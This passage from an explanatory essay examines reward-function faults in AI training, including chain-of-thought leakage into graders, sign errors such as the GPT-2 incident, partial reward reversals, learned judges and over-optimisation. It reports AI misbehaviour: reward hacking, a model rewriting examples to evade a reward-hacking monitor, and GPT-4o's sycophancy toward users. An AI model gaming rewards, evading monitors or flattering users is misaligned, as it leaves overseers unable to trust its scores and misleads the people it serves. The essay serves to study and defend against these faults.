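For small f, the last column is roughly 3 divided by f. At two minutes an episode, 100 episodes take a little over three hours, which fits Redwood Research's estimate of a few person-hours. Finding a 0.01% fault this way would take 1,000 hours.

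The August figures support the claim that a simple check would have caught the fault in Mythos Preview, since a check of 100 episodes would miss even a 5.1% fault only about once in 190 times. But they weaken the criticism over Opus 4.6, because if its share was really close to 0.2%, the same check would probably have missed the fault. Anthropic's reported target of 0.1% is even harder to verify, because 100 episodes would miss a fault of that size 90% of the time.

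The calculation also assumes that reviewers know what to look for. If they recognise a fault only a fraction d of the time, the chance of a miss becomes (1 − f × d)ⁿ. For the 8% fault, a reviewer who recognises one case in ten would miss it altogether 45% of the time. Redwood Research's own estimate is conditional on the reviewer knowing that keeping the chain of thought away from the reward code was a goal.

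Choosing episodes carefully can help more than inspecting more of them. Faults of this kind usually occur only in particular environments, so inspecting one episode from each environment will reveal any fault that affects all of that environment's episodes, even if the fault is rare across the whole run. Sampling from one part of training can also help if a fault is concentrated there. If a fault affected 0.01% of all episodes, and all of those fell within the last 1% of training, it would affect 1% of the episodes in that part, and a sample of 100 of them would include a faulty one 63% of the time. Redwood Research suggests giving extra attention to the end of training because it may have more influence on the finished model.

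### Changing an input that should not matter

Redwood Research also describes a test that needs no human reader. The software changes only the chain of thought in a recorded episode and runs the reward code again. If the chain of thought doesn't affect the reward, the score stays the same.

If a grader always gives the same input the same score, one changed score proves there is a fault. Regrading 30,000 episodes at four seconds each takes 33 hours of machine time, or 20 minutes on 100 machines, so it is practical to look for faults that a person would almost never find by sampling.

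Judge models complicate the test because their scores can vary even when the input stays the same. The software therefore also has to grade unchanged episodes repeatedly and look for differences larger than this ordinary variation, so it can miss small effects. OpenAI compared judges that could read the chain of thought with judges that could not. The two kinds agreed about as often as two judges without access whose instructions differed slightly. Redwood Research points out that if the two judges without access disagreed on 3% of episodes, the comparison could not rule out that access to the chain of thought changed 1% of the scores.

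Whether a test finds a fault also depends on how it changes the text. Suppose a judge ignores nearly everything in the chain of thought but lowers the score whenever the model mentions wanting power. Replacing the text with a neutral paraphrase would rarely reveal this. Redwood Research considers a case in which such mentions occur in 0.1% of the affected episodes. With 1.5% of all episodes affected, that is 15 episodes per million, but the model might still learn over a long training run to stop mentioning the subject. A better test would insert a sentence of the kind people worry about losing, such as "I could edit the tests instead", and compare the resulting score with the score after inserting a harmless sentence of the same length.

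Redwood Research thinks serious harm is unlikely in the OpenAI case. OpenAI's own measure of how well people can monitor its models' reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training, and Redwood says the evidence as a whole removed about 80% of its added concern.

Programmers can also prevent the fault by deleting the chain of thought before the record reaches the reward code. However, this removes only the text marked as reasoning, and models sometimes do part of their reasoning in the answer, which the grader has to read.

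The same method works for other inputs. Renaming a variable in a coding agent's fix or changing the order in which the grader receives the attempts should not change the fix's score. Programmers can also test changes that should affect the score. In the ten-line coding reward, adding one forbidden edit to an otherwise identical attempt should lower the score by exactly 0.5. If the score rises by 0.5, someone has flipped a sign, as happened in a 2019 experiment at OpenAI.

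### Tests before and during training

Unit tests are the easiest protection. For the ten-line reward function, a programmer could store the four worked attempts and have the computer check after every code change that they still score 0.96, 0.46, 0.55 and 0.60. If someone reverses the sign on line 9, the test fails within a second.

But these tests would not catch the function's fault of rewarding an agent for giving up, because a programmer who calculates the expected scores from the formula will repeat the fault. Hand-scored examples avoid this if the scorer looks at what the agent did without seeing the formula.

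Programmers can test a set of examples by inserting faults into the reward function and seeing which ones the examples catch. RLMutation does this for whole RL programs. Suppose someone deletes line 3 of the reward function, which restores the original test files. All four scores stay the same, because the only agent that edits a test file has also fixed the bug and passes all 20 tests either way. To catch this fault, the examples need a fifth attempt, in which the agent fixes nothing, spends 6 minutes, and rewrites a test file so that every test passes. With line 3 in place, 12 tests pass and the score is 0.6 − 0.04 − 0.5 = 0.06. Without it, all 20 pass and the score is 0.46.

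Two further attempts are worth grading for every coding task: one that changes nothing, which should fail, and the official fix, which should pass. If the attempt that changes nothing passes, the grader may be applying the official fix itself. If the official fix fails, the project may be only partly built, or the grader may depend on a website it cannot reach. These checks need no trained model and test the grader on the task's real files. Formal proof can give stronger assurance for some code, but only if someone can state exactly what the code should do.

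A short training run with a small model tests all the parts together. It can reveal a reversed sign, a grader that always returns 0, or commands that the software cannot interpret. The highest-scoring attempts are the most worth reading, because training will make similar attempts more common. Measures other than the score can also reveal faults. In one failed *LEGO-RL* run, the average number of turns per attempt fell from 18.9 to about one, because the model had stopped using its tools and was writing commands as ordinary text. A simple alarm that monitored agreement between the generation and training stages would have gone off eight updates before the team stopped the run.

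Developers can also compare a partly trained model with its predecessor. The August risk report describes a dataset for ordinary training by imitation that was meant to teach models to admit bad behaviour after it had occurred. A bug caused the data to also teach the model to behave badly. Partway through training, the model was about twice as likely as Mythos Preview had been at a similar point to continue a harmful response that someone else had begun. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from a point before it had introduced the dataset.

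A trial run with a small model can't reveal loopholes that only a stronger model would find, so developers also monitor the full run. Anthropic tested a main component of its monitoring on known examples of reward hacking, and the monitor detected about 90% of them often enough to raise a serious alarm. When Mythos Preview rewrote detectable examples to make them less obvious, it never avoided the alarm in one attempt. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, it succeeded for about 40% of them. Anthropic considers the 50-attempt test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against the monitor. The original examples that the monitor didn't reliably detect included models that did only the part of a task that would be graded, and one that stated a wrong answer so confidently that the judge model accepted it.

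## What a sign error does and what it costs

A sign error makes training reward what it should penalise, or the reverse. It may be a single wrong character in the reward code. Some sign errors produce nonsense that anyone would notice within minutes, while others produce a competent system that pursues the opposite of what its designers wanted. In language models, which of these happens often depends on a second term that programmers add to the reward.

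### The KL penalty

A language model can already write fluently when RL begins. If RL rewarded only the score, the model could drift into strange text that happens to score well. In OpenAI's 2019 experiments training GPT-2, an early language model, Ziegler and colleagues prevented this with a KL penalty, which lowers the score as the trained model drifts from the original. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ.

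Write ρ(y) for the probability that the original model writes a text y, and π(y) for the probability that the trained policy writes it. The score for the text is then

R(y) = r(y) − β ln(π(y)/ρ(y))

where r(y) is the reward and β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. For example, if the policy writes a text 15 times as often as the original model did and β is 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 × ln 15, or about 1.35 points. Averaged over everything the policy writes, the objective is

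E[r] − β × KL(π, ρ)

where E[r] is the expected reward. The policy that maximises this has a simple formula:

π*(y) = ρ(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With this definition of π*, the objective equals β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*). Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. The smaller β is, the further the reward can move the policy from the original model.

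In the 2019 style tasks, the penalty also helped define the task, because people judged only the style of each text and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

### Reversing one sign or all of them

Suppose a model can write four kinds of text, and β is 0.5. The last two columns show how often the best policy writes each kind when the signs are correct and when a programmer has reversed the sign of r but not that of the penalty.

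| Text | Original probability | r | Correct signs | r reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.91 | 0 | 25% | 29% |
| Good | 0.05 | +2 | 75% | 0.03% |
| Bad | 0.04 | −2 | 0.02% | 71% |
| Gibberish | 0.000001 | 0 | Under 0.0001% | Under 0.0001% |

With correct signs, the formula multiplies the probability of good text by exp(2/0.5), which is about 54.6, and divides the probability of bad text by the same number. Good text then has a weight of 0.05 × 54.6 = 2.73 out of a total of 3.64, or 75%. Reversing the sign of r swaps the two factors, so bad text has a weight of 2.18 out of 3.09, or about 71%. The penalty still works, so gibberish stays as rare as before and the reversed policy writes as fluently as the correct one.

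Reversing the whole objective has a different effect, because it rewards the policy for moving away from the original model. The best policy then puts all its probability on a single text. A policy that always writes y scores −r(y) − β ln ρ(y), which is 0.05 for the neutral text, −0.50 for the good one, 3.61 for the bad one and 6.91 for gibberish. Gibberish scores highest because the original model almost never wrote it. It also scores highest if only the penalty has the wrong sign, at 6.91 against 3.50 for the good text.

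The 2019 software could have made this worse. In some runs, it automatically adjusted β to hold the KL divergence at a target, raising β by up to 2% per step when the policy had drifted too far. If the objective rewards drift, raising β increases that reward, so the policy drifts further and the software raises β again. At 2% per step, β doubles in 35 steps.

### The GPT-2 incident

OpenAI was training GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way when someone reorganising the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), reversing the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent.

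Read literally, this is puzzling, because reversing both r and the penalty favours gibberish. The account makes sense if one reversal applied to the whole score R, including the penalty inside it, and the other applied to the penalty alone. The two reversals of the penalty would then cancel out and leave

−r(y) − β ln(π(y)/ρ(y))

which is the objective behind the last column of the table. This is a reconstruction, since OpenAI's description does not include the faulty code. But the model's output was fluent, which would be hard to explain if the penalty had ended up with the wrong sign.

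The output was also about as bad as the reward model could measure. Under the labelling instructions, the people who compared the texts had to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. The reward model had learned to score such text very low, so the reversed objective scored it very high. GPT-2 quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. Ziegler and colleagues called this "maximally bad output". It was bad by the standard of the labelling instructions, and the only harm they report is a failed training run.

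The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggest that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord could have prevented it. Any worker in Toyota's factories who sees a problem can pull this cord to stop the production line. The equivalent would let anyone labelling texts halt the training.

Without a cord to stop training, labellers who noticed the problem could only have gone on labelling, since they could still pick the least bad of four texts even when all four were explicit. More labels would not have corrected the fault. They would have made the reward model more accurate about which texts people disliked, and with the objective reversed, that accuracy would have led to worse texts.

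A stop cord also works only if someone sees the current output. When the team collected labels during training, they typically came back about 30 minutes after the model wrote the text, so a labeller could have pulled the cord fairly early. In runs that used only labels collected beforehand, no labeller would have seen the new text.

### Reversals that produce skill

Researchers have also reversed an objective on purpose. In 2020, the organisers of a conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company that looks for drugs for rare and communicable diseases, to talk about how software like its own could be misused. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, came up with the idea for a demonstration.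 Their software normally penalised molecules it predicted would be toxic. They made it reward predicted toxicity instead, and published the result in 2022.

In under six hours, the software generated tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical warfare agents and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic. A 2026 review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, points out that nobody made or tested any of them, so the study shows how easy it is to redirect such software but not how toxic the new molecules are. As with GPT-2, the rest of the system kept working. The software could still design plausible molecules, and it used its toxicity predictor, built to keep patients safe, to favor the toxic ones.

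Neither example involves a system that learns its skills from scratch, as AlphaZero does. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes points out that AlphaZero with a reversed reward would become superhuman at losing Othello. Trying to lose is in effect a different game, and it takes skill when the opponent is also trying to lose, because each player has to force the other to capture pieces.

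In many other tasks, failing is easy. A walking robot with a reversed reward can just fall over, and its programmers would notice straight away. A reversal is more likely to produce a capable system if doing badly takes skill, or if the system already has the skill when the reversal takes effect.

### Reversing only some of the scores

A fault may reverse the reward on only some attempts. For a grader that accepts or rejects each answer, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied the effect with a single number:

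J = (share of correct answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

A perfect grader has a J of 1, a coin toss 0 and a completely reversed grader −1. If a fault reverses a random fraction f of a perfect grader's verdicts, J is 1 − 2f. In the researchers' mathematical model, the policy improves if J is above 0, drifts in no consistent direction at 0 and gets steadily worse below 0. Above 0, errors mainly slow learning. With a quarter of the verdicts reversed, J is 0.5 and training takes about twice as many steps. The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted rewards. Its accuracy rose when J was above 0 and fell when J was below 0, as predicted.

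Some models tolerate many random reversals. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of grading errors, describes an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of maths questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a standard test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed 30%, although J was still 0.4.

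Real sign errors are rarely random, though. Suppose a training run has ten equally common environments and one of them has the wrong sign. J averages a safe-looking 0.8 over the whole run but is −1 in the faulty environment. A model that can tell the environments apart could learn the right behaviour in nine and the opposite in the tenth. Its recorded score would rise in all ten, because the faulty environment gives bad work high scores. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than how often they occur.

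A reversed pass-or-fail grader also differs from the reversed reward in the GPT-2 incident because it gives every wrong answer the same score, so it doesn't push the policy towards the worst one. The equations in Rad and colleagues imply that the policy would instead concentrate on whichever kind of wrong answer was most common at the start. For a coding agent, that might be a program with an ordinary bug.

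### Related mistakes

Programmers can reverse an objective by confusing a reward with a loss. A loss is a number that training is meant to minimise, and most machine learning outside RL uses one. Both are ordinary numbers, so a program can use one in place of the other without raising an error. The formula for training the reward model in the 2019 paper is called a "loss" but lacks the minus sign a loss needs. Software that minimised the formula as printed would have given the lowest scores to the texts people chose. The team's reward models worked, so the code presumably had the right sign.

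Swapping the labels in a set of human preferences has a similar effect. When people choose between two texts, A and B, programmers commonly assume that the chance of choosing A is

1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If the software reads "chosen" as "rejected", the reward model that fits the data best is −r. The KL penalty comes from a different part of the program and keeps its correct sign, so this mistake produces fluent bad text. Swapping only some of the labels weakens the reward. If people prefer A to B 90% of the time and a fault swaps one label in five, A is preferred in only 74% of the recorded comparisons, and the gap between the scores for A and B falls from 2.2 to about 1.0.

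Similar mistakes can occur without a typo. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for reaching a goal 20 steps away and loses 1 point per step, to encourage it to hurry. Its total for reaching the goal is 10 − 20 = −10 points. If it can end the episode on its first step, by switching itself off or driving into a pit, it loses only 1 point, so the best policy is to do that.

With a penalty of c per step, reaching the goal scores 10 − 20c and quitting scores −c, so the goal is better only if c is below 10/19, or about 0.53. Early in training, the agent may need a much smaller penalty. If it wanders for 200 steps before it finds the goal, quitting scores higher unless c is below about 0.05, and the agent may learn to quit before it discovers the short route. A larger penalty for quitting would also solve the problem, provided the programmers have thought of every way to quit.

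If someone types +1 per step instead of −1, the robot is rewarded for taking more steps instead of fewer. Walking straight to the goal earns 30 points, but wandering until a 200-step limit earns 200.

Reversing a small term can be harder to notice than reversing the main one. In the ten-line coding reward, changing the minus sign on line 8 to a plus turns the time penalty into a bonus. A correct fix then scores 1.04 if it takes 6 of the 30 minutes allowed, and 1.2 if it takes all 30. The agent still learns to fix bugs, so the programmers might conclude that it is just slow.

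### The dispute over AGI

The GPT-2 incident started an argument about whether the same mistake could cause a catastrophe with an AGI. People who consider this extremely unlikely argue that a reversed objective usually prevents a system from learning anything useful, as some of them know from making the mistake in their own work. If the system does learn, they say, its behaviour will be obviously wrong while it is still too weak to resist, and its developers will switch it off. It could not hide the problem at that stage, because it would not yet have learned the skills needed to deceive people. One of them put the chance that an AI trained from scratch on a reversed objective would kill everyone before anybody noticed at under one in a million, and went no lower only out of a general caution about tiny probabilities.

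The other side replies that the mistake has already happened at least once, at a major laboratory, while the developers were asleep. One person on this side first guessed that the odds of such a catastrophe were roughly 1 in 3,000, then lowered this to about 1 in 30,000 after hearing the objections. On this view, people would probably be more careful with an AGI, but that might lower the odds only by a factor of ten. This person still expected developers to catch the error in time.

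These figures do not all measure the same thing, and nobody derived them from data. For a catastrophe to happen, a reversal would have to get into the code, nobody could notice it in time, and the system would have to be capable enough to do enormous harm. If the chances were 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, the product would be one in a million. The GPT-2 incident is good evidence that the error can get into the code and some evidence that people can miss it for a whole training run, but it is no evidence of how dangerous a far more capable system would be. Multiplying the three numbers assumes that each already takes account of the others. For example, a team racing competitors might both write careless code and leave its training runs unwatched.

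The claim that a reversed sign prevents learning applies best to systems that start with no knowledge. GPT-2 could already write when RL began, and today's language models know far more than GPT-2 did. The sceptics accept that a sign error would be more dangerous in a system that already understands the world and then receives a goal to pursue literally. They doubt that anyone will build an AGI that way, and they think that if someone did, getting the goal right would be the larger problem.

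Developers also might not see a drop in performance, especially if they watch only one test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on a standard maths test even when training rewarded incorrect answers, while a Llama model gained nothing and eventually got worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise found that Qwen3-8B improved and two other models did not. It attributes the gain to contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test questions in earlier training and RL made it more likely to recall the answers. Gupta and Joshi consider the explanation unsettled, since other researchers attribute such gains to details of the learning algorithm or to the strength of the original model.

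A reversal could also occur after training, because some systems keep learning while people use them, often from records in a database. A programmer might change a field in the database so that 1 means "complaint" instead of "satisfied", and forget to update the program that learns from it. The system would already be capable, and the checks its developers ran before release would be out of date.

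### Whether a better specification makes a reversal worse

If an AI's goal captured human values perfectly, reversing its sign would produce the worst possible outcome by those values. A goal that had little to do with human values would be bad with either sign, but reversing it would not specifically produce the things people fear most. Some people conclude that progress in specifying human values increases the damage a sign error could do.

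The four-text example shows when this is true. Suppose it also includes an extremely bad kind of text, which the original model writes one time in 10,000, and the designers notice it and give it a reward of −6. If r has the wrong sign, the formula multiplies this text's probability by exp(12), or about 163,000, and it makes up 84% of the output. If the designers had given it −2, the same as other bad text, it would make up only about 0.2%. The rule about explicit content probably had this effect in the GPT-2 incident. Without that rule, the reversed model might have written gloomy stories instead.

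Only precision about the worst outcomes has this effect. Raising the reward for good text from +2 to +6, for example, would hardly change what the reversed policy writes. However, the cap at −2 makes the extremely bad text more likely when the signs are correct. The policy would then write it about once in 2 million times, compared with once in 6 billion if the text's reward were −6.

*Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) proposes that early AGI designs should be far from any design that would aim for an outcome worse than quick extinction. Yudkowsky calls the risk of such an outcome a hyperexistential risk. An AGI that maximises V, a full description of human values, is too close to such a design, because changing one sign would make it minimise V. Yudkowsky also worries about blackmail, because an AGI that represents V identifies the most effective threat anyone could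 make against it.

He considers adding a decoy to the goal. The AGI would maximise U = V + W, where W treats pieces of paper with a particular meaningless code on them as the worst thing that could exist. Suppose the AGI could use the same resources either to lower V by 1 point or, by making these papers, to lower W by 10 points. If U had the wrong sign, the AGI would fill the universe with the papers, which would kill everyone but do nothing worse.

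Yudkowsky explains that this would fail because an AGI with the correct sign would leave W out of any successor it built. It would see that these papers are a danger only because its own goal mentions them. He suggests choosing an event that would happen occasionally anyway, that nobody cares about and that is easy to prevent. The AGI would then have a reason to keep W and would spend little effort preventing the event. Even this version protects only against a reversal of the whole of U. If the error affects V alone, the AGI maximises −V + W, so it avoids the decoy and minimises human values.

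Another suggestion makes the goal symmetrical. Let U be a measure of how good the outcome is, between 0 and 1, and let X be a trivial choice that the AI can set to 1 or −1, such as the position of a switch. The goal is X × U, which ranges from −1 to 1 and reaches both extremes at the best outcome, with the switch at −1 for the minimum and 1 for the maximum. Reversing the sign therefore changes only where the AI sets the switch. However, an AI with the correct sign that leaves the switch at −1 can raise its score from −1 to 0 by making the outcome worse, and a learning system could get stuck there. The design also doesn't protect against a mistake in U.

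Yudkowsky prefers not to give an early AGI a full representation of human values. The AGI would carry out limited tasks and avoid all side effects that its operators had not approved, without a list of which side effects are worst. If it learned from labelled examples, people would give "dead" and "worse than dead" the same label, much like the cap at −2. Reversing the sign of its goal could still lead to extinction, but the goal would not contain the information needed to aim for anything worse.

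He does not think the same strategy can prevent ordinary catastrophes, because anything powerful enough to save the world is also close to something that could destroy it. Developers have to prevent those errors directly, just as calculator makers make sure 17 + 17 does not come out as −34.

The proposal is harder to apply to language models, which learn about cruelty and suffering from human writing even when the reward function leaves them out. Developers can't easily keep that information out of the model. The proposal also conflicts with a common hope in AI alignment work that an AGI will learn human values in full. The less an AGI's goal contains about the worst outcomes, the more its safety depends on the limits on its tasks and side effects.

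### Cheap defences

Developers can guard against sign errors without first settling the odds of a catastrophe, because the basic precautions take little work. Ordinary tests of the reward code catch many sign errors, but a test that checks only r can miss a sign that changes later in the program. A better test runs the whole training step. The programmers take two texts that everyone would rank the same way, run one update, and check that the better text has become more probable relative to the worse one. This would detect a reversed reward, a loss used in place of a reward, or swapped preference labels.

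The KL penalty needs a separate test. The programmers can start with a policy that has already drifted from the original model, give every text the same reward and run an update, which should move the policy back towards the original. If the reconstruction of the GPT-2 bug is right, the code with that bug would have passed this test and failed the one with two texts.

Programmers can also make sign errors harder to commit. If the software gives rewards and losses different data types, it can report an error whenever someone uses one as the other. A single function can then convert between them, so the program has only one minus sign that turns rewards into losses. For a critical system, two people can write the reward code independently and compare their results on the same attempts.

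Reading samples during training takes little time. The GPT-2 style runs had about 1,950 batches. Someone who read five texts after every hundredth batch would read fewer than 100 texts in the whole run, each about a sentence long. If 71% of the output were bad, as in the table, the chance of finding no bad texts among five would be about 0.2%.

At night, an automatic check can do the same job, as long as it does not use the reward it is checking. For example, a separate program could measure how often the model writes explicit text and pause the run if the rate rises to ten times that of the original model. For skills such as maths, the check should use problems written after the model's training data was collected, so the model cannot have memorised the answers.

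A system that continues to learn after release needs the same checks whenever someone changes the data or settings it learns from. Error-correcting memory can protect against a cosmic ray that flips a stored sign, but not against a wrong sign that a programmer typed.

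## Replacing written rules with learned judges

Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer, so even thoroughly tested reward code may not reward what programmers want. They can instead score outputs with a reward model, which learns from people's choices, or a judge model, which reads instructions in English.

### Training a reward model from comparisons

In OpenAI's 2019 experiments with GPT-2, Ziegler and colleagues trained their reward models in four steps:

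1. The original model writes four texts in response to the same passage, and a labeller picks the best one.
2. The programmers copy the language model and replace its last layer, so that it outputs one number, r(y), for a text y instead of predicting the next word.
3. Training adjusts this copy until the texts people chose tend to get higher numbers than the texts they rejected.
4. RL trains the policy to score well on the copy, with a KL penalty.

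The team asked labellers to choose between texts because people gave inconsistent answers when asked for a precise score. Showing four texts at a time also saved labellers from rereading the passage for every comparison.

The third step minimises a preference loss. For one label, it is

loss = −ln[ exp(r(chosen)) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄)) ]

The fraction is the probability that the reward model assigns to the labeller's choice. If all four texts have the same score, the fraction is 25% and the loss is 1.39. If the chosen text scores 1 and the others 0, the fraction is 48% and the loss is 0.74. Raising the chosen text's score to 2 reduces the loss to 0.34. Adding 100 to all four scores leaves the loss unchanged, because the loss depends only on the differences between them. The team therefore rescaled the scores to average 0 on the original model's texts.

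The labels were noisy. When the researchers labelled texts themselves, they agreed with one another on which of four texts was best about 60% of the time. They agreed with the hired labellers 38% of the time on the happy-style task and 46% on one of the summarisation tasks. Guessing would give 25%. Thousands of labels average out random disagreement, but not a habit that most labellers share.

### Scoring against a rubric or a constitution

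A judge model can start work without any new labels. It reads the attempt and a set of written instructions, often a rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use rubrics in which every criterion has a weight and the judge answers yes or no to each. The score is

(weights of good features present + weights of bad features absent) / total weight

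Rubrics need worked examples, just as code does. A rubric for the coding agent might give 5 points for fixing the bug, 1 for explaining the change clearly and 4 for not editing protected files. An honest fix with a clear explanation scores 10/10, and the same fix with an edited protected test scores 6/10. But an agent that changes nothing and clearly explains why scores 5/10, the same as one that makes an honest partial fix and explains it clearly.

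A constitution is a longer document that describes how a model should behave in general. Using one as a source of reward goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022), a method from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* explains that a model first learns to criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles. In the RL phase, a model uses the same principles to choose the less harmful answer, replacing the human comparisons.

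The current constitution has a larger role. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude uses it to write training conversations and to rank possible responses. Joe Carlsmith (2026), who helped write the constitution, said in a talk at Yale Law School that using it to create and grade training data matters more than giving it to the model as instructions. Apart from a few absolute prohibitions, the constitution mostly lists considerations for the model to weigh sensibly. It gives no number for how much honesty is worth compared with helpfulness, so that trade-off depends on the grading model.

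### What the coding agent's designers gain and lose

With a judge, the ten-line coding reward shrinks to a single call:

```
1  function reward(attempt, task):
2      return ask_judge(INSTRUCTIONS, task, attempt)
```

The designers could give the judge their original sentence, "Fix the bug promptly and leave the tests alone", and ask for a score between 0 and 1. A good judge would probably rank a slow partial fix above giving up, although the instructions don't mention giving up. The designers also no longer have to decide how many minutes count as prompt.

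However, each call costs more. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives prices for a cheap judge and a strong one. The cheap judge costs $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written, and the strong one costs $3 and $15. If the judge read 40,000 tokens and wrote 1,000 for each attempt, judging an attempt would cost about $0.007 with the cheap judge and $0.135 with the strong one.

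| Judge | One attempt | 1,024 attempts | 100 updates of 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | $0.0066 | $7 | $680 |
| Strong | $0.135 | $138 | $13,800 |

Yang and colleagues trained with the cheap judge and used the strong one only for occasional checks, which they describe as normal practice.

The specification also becomes harder to inspect. Anyone can see from line 9 of the original function that it subtracts 0.5 points for a forbidden edit. The judge's penalty for the same edit depends on weights throughout the model and may vary from one attempt to the next. To estimate it, the designers would have to run the judge on many pairs of attempts that differ only in that edit. Even the 2019 reward models were built on a network with 774 million parameters, which would take a person more than 24 years to read at one per second.

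The designers would probably keep the lines that run the tests and count the changed files, because code does both more reliably than a judge and with less compute. A judge is better suited to things code cannot check.

### Preferences that nobody wrote down

A reward model learns what labellers choose, which may differ from what the researchers asked for. For the summarisation tasks, Ziegler and colleagues told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but gave no instruction about copying. The trained models copied whole sentences 71% of the time when summarising Reddit posts and 98% when summarising news articles.

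Copying is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers checked 30 of the trained model's summaries for each dataset and found 26 accurate for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with six for each from the original model. Labellers also preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones, 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news, which accuracy doesn't explain. The team suspected that labellers were checking for copied sentences because this was quicker than checking the facts. Taking the first three sentences of the source did even better, beating the trained model in 55% of Reddit comparisons and 60% of news comparisons.

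No programmer would have written a rule that added points for copying, and the reward code contained no such rule. The researchers found the preference for copying by studying the trained model's output. Labels arrived throughout training, which made quality control difficult, and the team did not catch the problem in time.

A learned score can also upset a balance between several rewards. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

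Suppose flattery lowers an answer's main score by 1 and raises its predicted user rating by 3. If the rating is added to the main score with weight w, flattery changes the total by 3w − 1, so training favours it whenever w is above one third. In *Lecture 9* of an online course on training with human feedback, Nathan Lambert suspects that RL will always optimise whichever reward is easiest to raise.

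OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and most trial users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started.

Another of OpenAI's rewards taught its models to talk about goblins. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The habit also spread to answers without the personality, probably in part because later training reused text the models had written.

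The goblins did little harm, but they show how such a preference can be found. OpenAI compared the scores of answers with and without the creature words, much as a programmer would change one input to a faulty grader, and did not have to interpret the reward's internal workings. The comparison was easy once staff had noticed the goblins, but a preference for subtly overconfident answers would be harder to notice.

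### When the score rises and quality falls

Some faults in a learned score appear only under heavy training. At first, the policy improves on both the learned score and the true goal. Later, the score keeps rising while true quality falls. This is called over-optimisation. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. An over-optimised policy can earn high scores on new examples too, because the fault is in the learned score itself.

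*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. Training is harmful when it increases the bias instead of the quality. Suppose a model writes ordinary texts 90% of the time, good ones 9.99% and trick texts 0.01%. The judge gives them 0, 2 and 4 points, but their true values are 0, 2 and −2. The KL formula used for the GPT-2 sign error then gives the best policy for each strength of the penalty, β:

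| β | Good texts | Trick texts | Judge's average score | True average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0.3% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 82% | 4.5% | 1.82 | 1.55 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 96% | 3.91 | −1.83 |

The judge is wrong about only one in 10,000 of the original model's texts, so it would score almost perfectly on an ordinary accuracy test. But if the penalty is weak enough, the policy writes almost only that text.

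Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this pattern in 2023. Human judgements were too expensive to collect throughout training, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. As Lambert recounts, the proxies' scores kept rising while the large model's score peaked and then fell. With larger proxies, the decline started later and was more gradual.

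Rubrics have the same problem. Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions and graded it every 20 steps with both the judge used in training and a stronger one. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. If the stronger judge were always too harsh by the same amount, that could not explain this pattern, but errors that changed during training could.

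Their remedy drops a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at every step, so that no shortcut earns points every time. All attempts at the same question are still scored on the same criteria. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the late-training score on science from 50.4 to 57.4, but quality still fell 16.4 points from its peak. As a complementary approach, *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins.

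### Better judges and incomplete rubrics

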